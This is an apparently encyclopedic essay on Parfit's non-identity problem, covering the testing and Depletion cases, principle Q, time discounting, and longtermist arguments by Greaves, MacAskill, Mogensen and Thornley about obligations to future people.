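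If these conditions are the disability's only causes, 2,000 children a year now have it, and either programme would halve the number. But if we cancel Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 people a year will have the disability who could have been born without it. If we cancel Preconception Testing, 1,000 people a year will have it who would otherwise never have existed. Their lives are worth living, so our decision is not worse for them. Parfit supposes that testing could not start for a year, so that none of the children has been conceived yet, and that those we could have cured will never find out that we could have.

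Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He argues that it is equally bad for people to have the disability whether or not we could have cured them, because the fact that we could have cured them does not make them worse off than people we could not have cured. Nor do the people we can cure have a stronger claim to help. They are merely luckier, since the others would have an equal claim if we could cure them. Parfit adds that he would prefer Preconception Testing if it achieved results in even a few more cases.

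McMahan and Savulescu disagree, because only Pregnancy Testing is better for the children it helps. If *w* were a half, Preconception Testing would have to help 2,000 children a year to be as good. They can also resist Parfit's argument by saying that the people we could cure have a stronger claim, because cancelling Preconception Testing would make nobody worse off. The dispute is about whether such a claim matters, so much of the support for the No-Difference View has to come from our judgement about the case itself.

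In 1984 Parfit said he knew more people who accepted that judgement than people who rejected it. By 2017 he admitted that most people who had thought about the problem did not yet share his view, though he had assumed they would. In *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) asked 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon* about a similar pair of programmes, both aimed at the Zika virus, which can cause disability in a child whose mother catches it during pregnancy. Respondents chose between funding mosquito repellent, which protects children who would exist anyway, and contraception, which lets women delay pregnancy and so have different children.

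At first, 52% preferred repellent, 37% preferred contraception and 11% had no preference. After the researchers explained the non-identity problem, 19% had no preference, mainly because some people no longer favoured contraception. When respondents explained their choices, 135 mentioned non-identity. Of these, 116 said it had not influenced them, 5 said it had influenced them somewhat, and 14 said it had been decisive.

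This gives the No-Difference View some support, but other considerations also influenced the answers. Many respondents favoured repellent because they thought contraception limited women's freedom, and others believed one option would work better, although the survey described them as equally effective. The sample was also unusual, since half the respondents had graduate degrees and all had chosen to answer an advertisement.

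Doolabh and colleagues also asked whether Depletion would be wrong and whether it would harm people, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). On average, respondents agreed with both, at 2.5 and 2.4 respectively. The researchers conclude that respondents either misunderstood the problem or thought that we can harm people without making them worse off. If they misunderstood it, they were confused in the way Boonin describes. In either case, we cannot tell whether they would object as strongly if they thought Depletion harmed no one.

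### What Q covers

Parfit states the No-Difference View's verdict as a principle, Q: if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. Suppose that a billion later people would have a quality of life of 100 under Conservation, and a billion different people would have 75 under Lesser Depletion. Q implies that Lesser Depletion has a bad effect, although no one in the second billion has lost 25 points. Q would also imply this if the same billion people existed under either policy.

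The narrow person-affecting view agrees with Q only when the same people exist either way. Most moral thinking is about such choices, which may be why the narrow view seems obvious. Parfit compares it to Newton's laws, which we can accept in ordinary cases but not in all. If the No-Difference View is right, the narrow view also draws a distinction where none should be drawn, like a rule that it is wrong to enslave white people.

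Q implies that things would have been better if Ben, who lives four centuries after Greater Depletion, had never existed and someone else had lived a better life in his place. This is an uncomfortable conclusion for Ben, but Parfit accepts such claims and says he could accept one about himself. They do not imply that Ben's existence is bad or that he ought to regret it.

Q is not a full solution, because it applies only when the same number of people would exist in either outcome. Several principles imply Q but conflict in other cases. Suppose that Lesser Depletion also doubled the later population, so that two billion people had a well-being level of 75 instead of one billion having 100. Total well-being would be 50% higher, but average well-being would be lower. Maximising the average would favour Conservation, but it would also count against having a very happy child whenever everyone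 else was even happier.

Maximising the total is the simplest way to extend Q, but it leads to what Parfit calls the repugnant conclusion. For any large population with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger population whose existence would be better, even though the lives in it are barely worth living. Parfit hoped that Theory X would avoid this conclusion and explain why Q is true.

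### Benefits to different people

In 2017 Parfit said he had made "a bad mistake" in relying on impersonal principles like Q, which do not mention what is good or bad for particular people. He now relied on the idea that being caused to exist can benefit someone, which he had earlier called only defensible. Suppose that Sam would have 50 years of suffering if he existed. This would be bad for him, although never existing would not have been better for him, because suffering is bad in itself and not by comparison. If an existence can be bad for someone in this way, Parfit thinks, it can also be good for someone.

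Depletion is then good for Ben, who has 51, but much less good for him than Conservation would have been for Carla, who would have had 100. Depletion is therefore worse in one way according to Parfit's Wide Principle, which counts benefits to people. But nobody has a complaint under it, because Carla never exists if the community depletes. Parfit admits there is moral force in the idea that a wrong act must wrong someone, but he replies that avoiding complaints is not our only aim, since we can also give people reasons to be grateful.

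For cases where different numbers of people would exist, Parfit says that an outcome can be better in one way if it gives people a greater total benefit, and in another way if it benefits each person more. In *Reasons and Persons* he considered only the total benefit, and rejected a principle based on it because it seemed to imply the repugnant conclusion. The table applies both standards to only the later people in Depletion.

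| Policy and later population | Benefit to each | Benefit to all together |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation, 1 billion | 100 | 100 billion |
| Lesser Depletion, 1 billion | 75 | 75 billion |
| Lesser Depletion, 2 billion | 75 | 150 billion |
| Greater Depletion, 2 billion | 51 | 102 billion |

With equal numbers, Conservation is better both in how much it benefits people together and in how much it benefits each person. It also seems better than Greater Depletion with twice the population, which would benefit people together by 2% more but each person by only about half as much. The small gain in total benefit can hardly make up for the loss to each person. Conservation is harder to compare with Lesser Depletion with twice the population. Parfit discusses the same figures, with one group at 100 and another twice as large at 75, and does not say which outcome is better.

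In a more extreme case, Parfit does judge that one million people at level 1,000 would be better than 100 billion people at level 1, because the second outcome benefits people together 100 times more but benefits each person 1,000 times less. But if the larger population were 1,000 times larger still, it would benefit people together 100,000 times more, while the benefit to each person stayed the same. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, Parfit needs to claim further that no increase in the total can make up for a great enough loss in the quality of people's lives. He says that we might justifiably believe this, but he does not derive it from his two standards. He also grants that counting total benefits at all might help more complicated arguments for the repugnant conclusion.

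He also considers only outcomes in which everyone is equally well off. Depletion as a whole does not meet this condition, since people alive now have 52 and those who live after Lesser Depletion have 75, so we cannot yet use his principle to weigh Anna's 2 points against the better lives that others could have had. Parfit submitted the paper on 1 January 2017 with the word "unfinished" at the end, and died early the next morning.

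## The cases in arguments about the long-term future

If Parfit is right, the lower quality of life that Depletion causes counts against the policy even if nobody will have a complaint. Its defenders then cannot justify ignoring people in the distant future by saying that those people will owe their lives to our choice and so have no complaint against us. But this does not settle how much weight distant people should get, and some would give them little weight because they live so far away in time.

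### Distance in time

Economists often apply a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of a future cost or benefit by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. Parfit objects that at 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. His figure is correct but cautious. Each year of delay divides the weight of a death by 1.05, and the deaths he compares are 499 years apart, so the exact ratio is 1.05 to the power 499, or about 37 billion. At the same rate, if the Risky Policy killed 10,000 people 500 years from now, their deaths together would count for less than a millionth of one death today.

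Parfit thinks that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. If I shoot an arrow into a distant wood and wound someone, the person's distance from me is no excuse. Later effects are usually harder to predict, but he thinks the link between delay and uncertainty is too rough to justify discounting them at a fixed yearly rate.

Discounting and the non-identity problem can each arise without the other. The same people exist whatever the technician does, so non-identity gives him no excuse, though a discount rate would largely excuse him. The woman who won't wait two months to conceive has her child within a year, so discounting hardly affects her case, and the difficulty comes entirely from non-identity.

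According to Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021), Duncan Purves has tried to connect time discounting with the non-identity problem. Purves argues that the later people live, the more likely they are to owe their existence to a policy, and so to have some reason to be glad of it. This could support some discounting, but not at a fixed rate for ever. On any of Parfit's estimates, everyone in the community will owe their existence to the policy after three centuries at most, and further delay then makes no difference. If the No-Difference View is right, the argument does not support discounting at all.

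Lloyd defends the unpopular view that nearness in time strengthens some duties. He imagines someone who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people he has asked would stop the earlier one. But he thinks discounting is plausible only if the weight given to future people never falls below some level above zero, which rules out the discount rate that Parfit attacks.

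### Better lives and more lives

Longtermists think effects on the far future are one of the main concerns in judging what we do now, and strong longtermists think they are the main concern. Some of their proposals aim to make future lives better, assuming there will be people, and others aim to prevent human extinction.

Depletion bears directly on proposals to improve future lives, such as Conservation. Q implies that Conservation's later effects are better, even though it benefits none of the people who would have lived under Depletion. Q does not apply to extinction, because it compares only outcomes in which the same number of people live. For example, a billion later people might live at 100 if humanity survives, but there would be no later people if it does not.

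The claim that the empty future is worse because those people would never exist depends on a further premise about the value of adding lives. Parfit raises this question with a couple who could have a happy child. The child would make life neither better nor worse for them or, on balance, for anyone else. Some people think the couple have a moral reason to have the child. Others think they have none, and can consistently still object to Depletion. The principle that we should maximise total well-being would supply the premise, but it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

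In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley gives an example that shows how much can depend on whether the absence of future lives is a loss. You can give $4,500 to a malaria charity and save a child who will live another 70 years, or give it to an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. You think the second gift would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion, and that survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion good lives of about 70 years each. The expected gain is ten lives, or 700 years. If the absence of those lives would be no loss, this gain doesn't count in favour of the second gift, although the nuclear charity might still protect people who are alive now.

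### The case for improving the future

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill recognise this weakness. They defend efforts to prevent extinction, but concede that the value of these efforts may depend on controversial claims about population. They therefore also base their argument on efforts that would improve the lives of a large future population while leaving its size roughly the same.

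Such an effort can matter for very long only if its effects don't fade. Greaves and MacAskill look for situations in which the world may soon settle into one of several lasting conditions, some much better than others, and we can affect which. Their main example is a government or an artificial superintelligence that takes control of civilisation and keeps it indefinitely. They estimate that $1 billion of well-directed spending would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe this century by at least 0.001 percentage points. On their most conservative estimate of the number of future beings, 100 trillion, each $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives. They estimate that the best short-term alternative, malaria nets, saves 0.025 lives per $100. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has an example closer to Depletion, in which climate change slows growth and leaves civilisation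 poorer indefinitely.

Q supports only part of this argument. It applies only to populations of exactly the same size, so the argument needs a slightly broader principle for populations of roughly the same size. Q also ranks outcomes without measuring how much worse one is than another. To reach enormous totals, the argument must add up differences across trillions of people. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermists therefore have to defend a fully aggregative view, on which enough small benefits to many people can outweigh a large benefit to one.

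The narrow person-affecting view would block nearly all of the argument. If what we do determines who will live in the far future, the worse future is not worse for any of those people. Effects on people who will exist either way would still matter, and these include everyone alive now, who would have much to lose from extinction or a tyrannical government. Many person-affecting views also hold that lives not worth living make an outcome worse, which could matter if the tyranny were bad enough. But the argument would get no support from billions of future people living at level 75 instead of different people living at level 100.

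Greaves and MacAskill reject the narrow view in a footnote, calling it implausible because it prevents us from comparing outcomes in which different people exist. Their argument depends on rejecting this view, and Parfit's cases are among the best reasons for doing so.

### Better, but not obligatory

Even if one future would be much better than another, we may have no obligation to bring it about. Most people think that we may sometimes refuse to make a large sacrifice, and that we must not violate someone's rights just to get a better result. Greaves and MacAskill think that when the stakes are high, these permissions and constraints tend to be insignificant by comparison, so we ought simply to do whatever is best. Mogensen calls this idea the Stakes Principle in *Staking Our Future*, which responds to the 2019 version of their argument.

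Mogensen's counterexample comes from Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match with an hour left. Many people think we should free him however many viewers would miss the match. Yet with enough viewers, the better outcome seems to be the one where they see it. Relieving a large group of slightly milder pain would be better than relieving Jones, relieving a larger group of even milder pain would be better still, and so on until we reach viewers who are merely annoyed. If we may still free Jones, we are not always obliged to bring about the best outcome, even when the stakes are enormous.

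By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill had a more cautious principle, which applies only when no serious constraints are involved and our own prerogatives are comparatively minor. Jones's case seems to be a problem for this principle too, since leaving him there violates no ordinary constraint against harming people, and we would not be freeing him for our own sake. But Mogensen agrees that the example does not settle the question about the future, because future people may have much more at stake than a football match. He also does not think that one certain rescue should always come before any number of less certain ones, since that would mean saving one patient instead of vaccinating millions.

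His main argument uses the non-identity problem. Hiroko has an infection, and any child she conceives now will be born blind. If she waits a year, she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's well-being, and he agrees that it would be better if she waited. He then considers two other choices:

1. If Hiroko could have only the blind child or no child, she could permissibly have the child.
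2. If she could have only the sighted child or no child, she could permissibly have none.

If Hiroko may choose the blind child over no child, and no child over the sighted child, we would expect that she may also choose the blind child over the sighted one. Mogensen admits that permissibility does not always carry over in this way. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to yourself, and you may play video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the date to play video games. He thinks such exceptions need an explanation, though, and finds no good one here. The explanation cannot be that remaining childless would be too great a sacrifice, because we can suppose that Hiroko would be equally happy with or without a child.

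Mogensen explains the verdict with Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's strength to *justify* an act that would otherwise be wrong and its strength to *require* an act. The reason to save the stranger has great justifying strength, since it excuses breaking the date, but little requiring strength. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the goodness of a new person's life can justify creating that person but can never require it. In the worked example, the better lives under Conservation could justify denying present people 2 points each, so the community may conserve, but it may also deplete. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of the paper adds that if we choose not to work for the far future, we cannot use the far future as an excuse for neglecting our duties to people alive now.

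Mogensen argues that a choice about one child can tell us something about the whole future, even though the stakes may seem too small, because Hiroko could face the same choice again and again. If she may decline to wait on any one occasion, she may decline on all of them, and the total difference in value can then be as large as we like. He adds that our intuitions are weaker when neither child would be badly off. Few people think a woman must wait in order to have a child with unusually good senses instead of normal ones. Lesser Depletion resembles that choice, since the later people live much better than we do either way.

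The step from one choice to many is open to doubt. I may refuse to give a small sum to charity today, but it doesn't follow that I may refuse every day of my life. Mogensen can answer that reasons with no requiring strength still have none when we add them together. But this answer assumes the Non-Requiring View, so the repeated choice gives us no further reason to believe that view.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to this kind of argument, though without naming Mogensen. They say governments clearly ought to act against climate change, even though almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious policy will change who those people are. If non-identity removed our obligations, they argue, concern for well-being might not oblige us to act. This is a fair challenge, but less decisive than they suggest. Climate change will also harm many people who will exist whatever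 we do, and that may be enough to require action. The obligation might also come from rights, or from the wrong of exposing people to risk. The reply works best for damage centuries from now, where it relies on much the same judgement as Depletion.

### Division and identity

Thornley classes Mogensen's view as person-affecting and argues against all such views. His argument uses fission, an imaginary process in which one person divides into two, each related to the original as you are related to yourself yesterday. It is hard to say whether the two are the original person or new people, and person-affecting views treat the welfare of new people differently from that of existing people. Thornley argues that defenders of these views must either accept versions of the troubling results of impersonal views, such as a requirement to make great sacrifices to create people, or abandon the idea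 that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

Thornley also argues, more briefly, that if questions about identity are sometimes empty, with no answer to discover, our obligations cannot depend on the answers. A defender of the narrow view could accept this and reply that identity is not in doubt in Depletion, since Ben and Carla, who live under different policies four centuries from now, are plainly two people. His arguments may weaken the motive for the narrow view, but they do not show how strong the objection to Depletion is.

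### What officials may say

Parfit ends his 1983 paper by asking whether we may say that the Risky Policy or Depletion would be against the interests of future people, or let others go on believing it. He answers that if we think non-identity makes no moral difference, the false claim is a convenient shorthand and not seriously misleading, but if we think it does make a difference, concealing the point would be dishonest. Parfit admits that even if he held the second view, he would be tempted to conceal the point, because he would not want people to care less about the remote effects of policy.

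The problem with this answer is that the same statement can mislead some listeners and not others. An official who accepts the No-Difference View may use the shorthand innocently, but a minister who rejects that view could approve a costly safety measure because of a loss that nobody will suffer. Officials also have little need for the shorthand, since they can truthfully say that buried waste may kill thousands of people, or that people will live much less well than others could have lived. Both statements give the minister a reason to hesitate, and neither implies that the victims would have been better off under another policy.

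Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, imagines a generation that spends money on trivial benefits for itself instead of on limiting climate change. He argues that this generation wrongs the people who will live two thousand years from now, and wrongs them at the time of the decision, even if a later generation prevents the damage. He thinks these "expected persons", people sufficiently likely to exist, already have rights, which are weaker than those of present people but can sometimes override them. In his view, these rights make the long-term future a key moral priority but do not support strong longtermism.

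There will very likely be people in two thousand years, but the chance that any particular person will be among them is minute, as it was for Dora. The rights must therefore belong to whoever turns out to live then, and we again have to explain how a policy can wrong people who owe their existence to it. A lawsuit over climate change would face the same difficulty. Claimants alive now can argue that emissions will leave them worse off. But if they sue on behalf of people born centuries later, the defendant can reply that those people would never have existed without the emissions.
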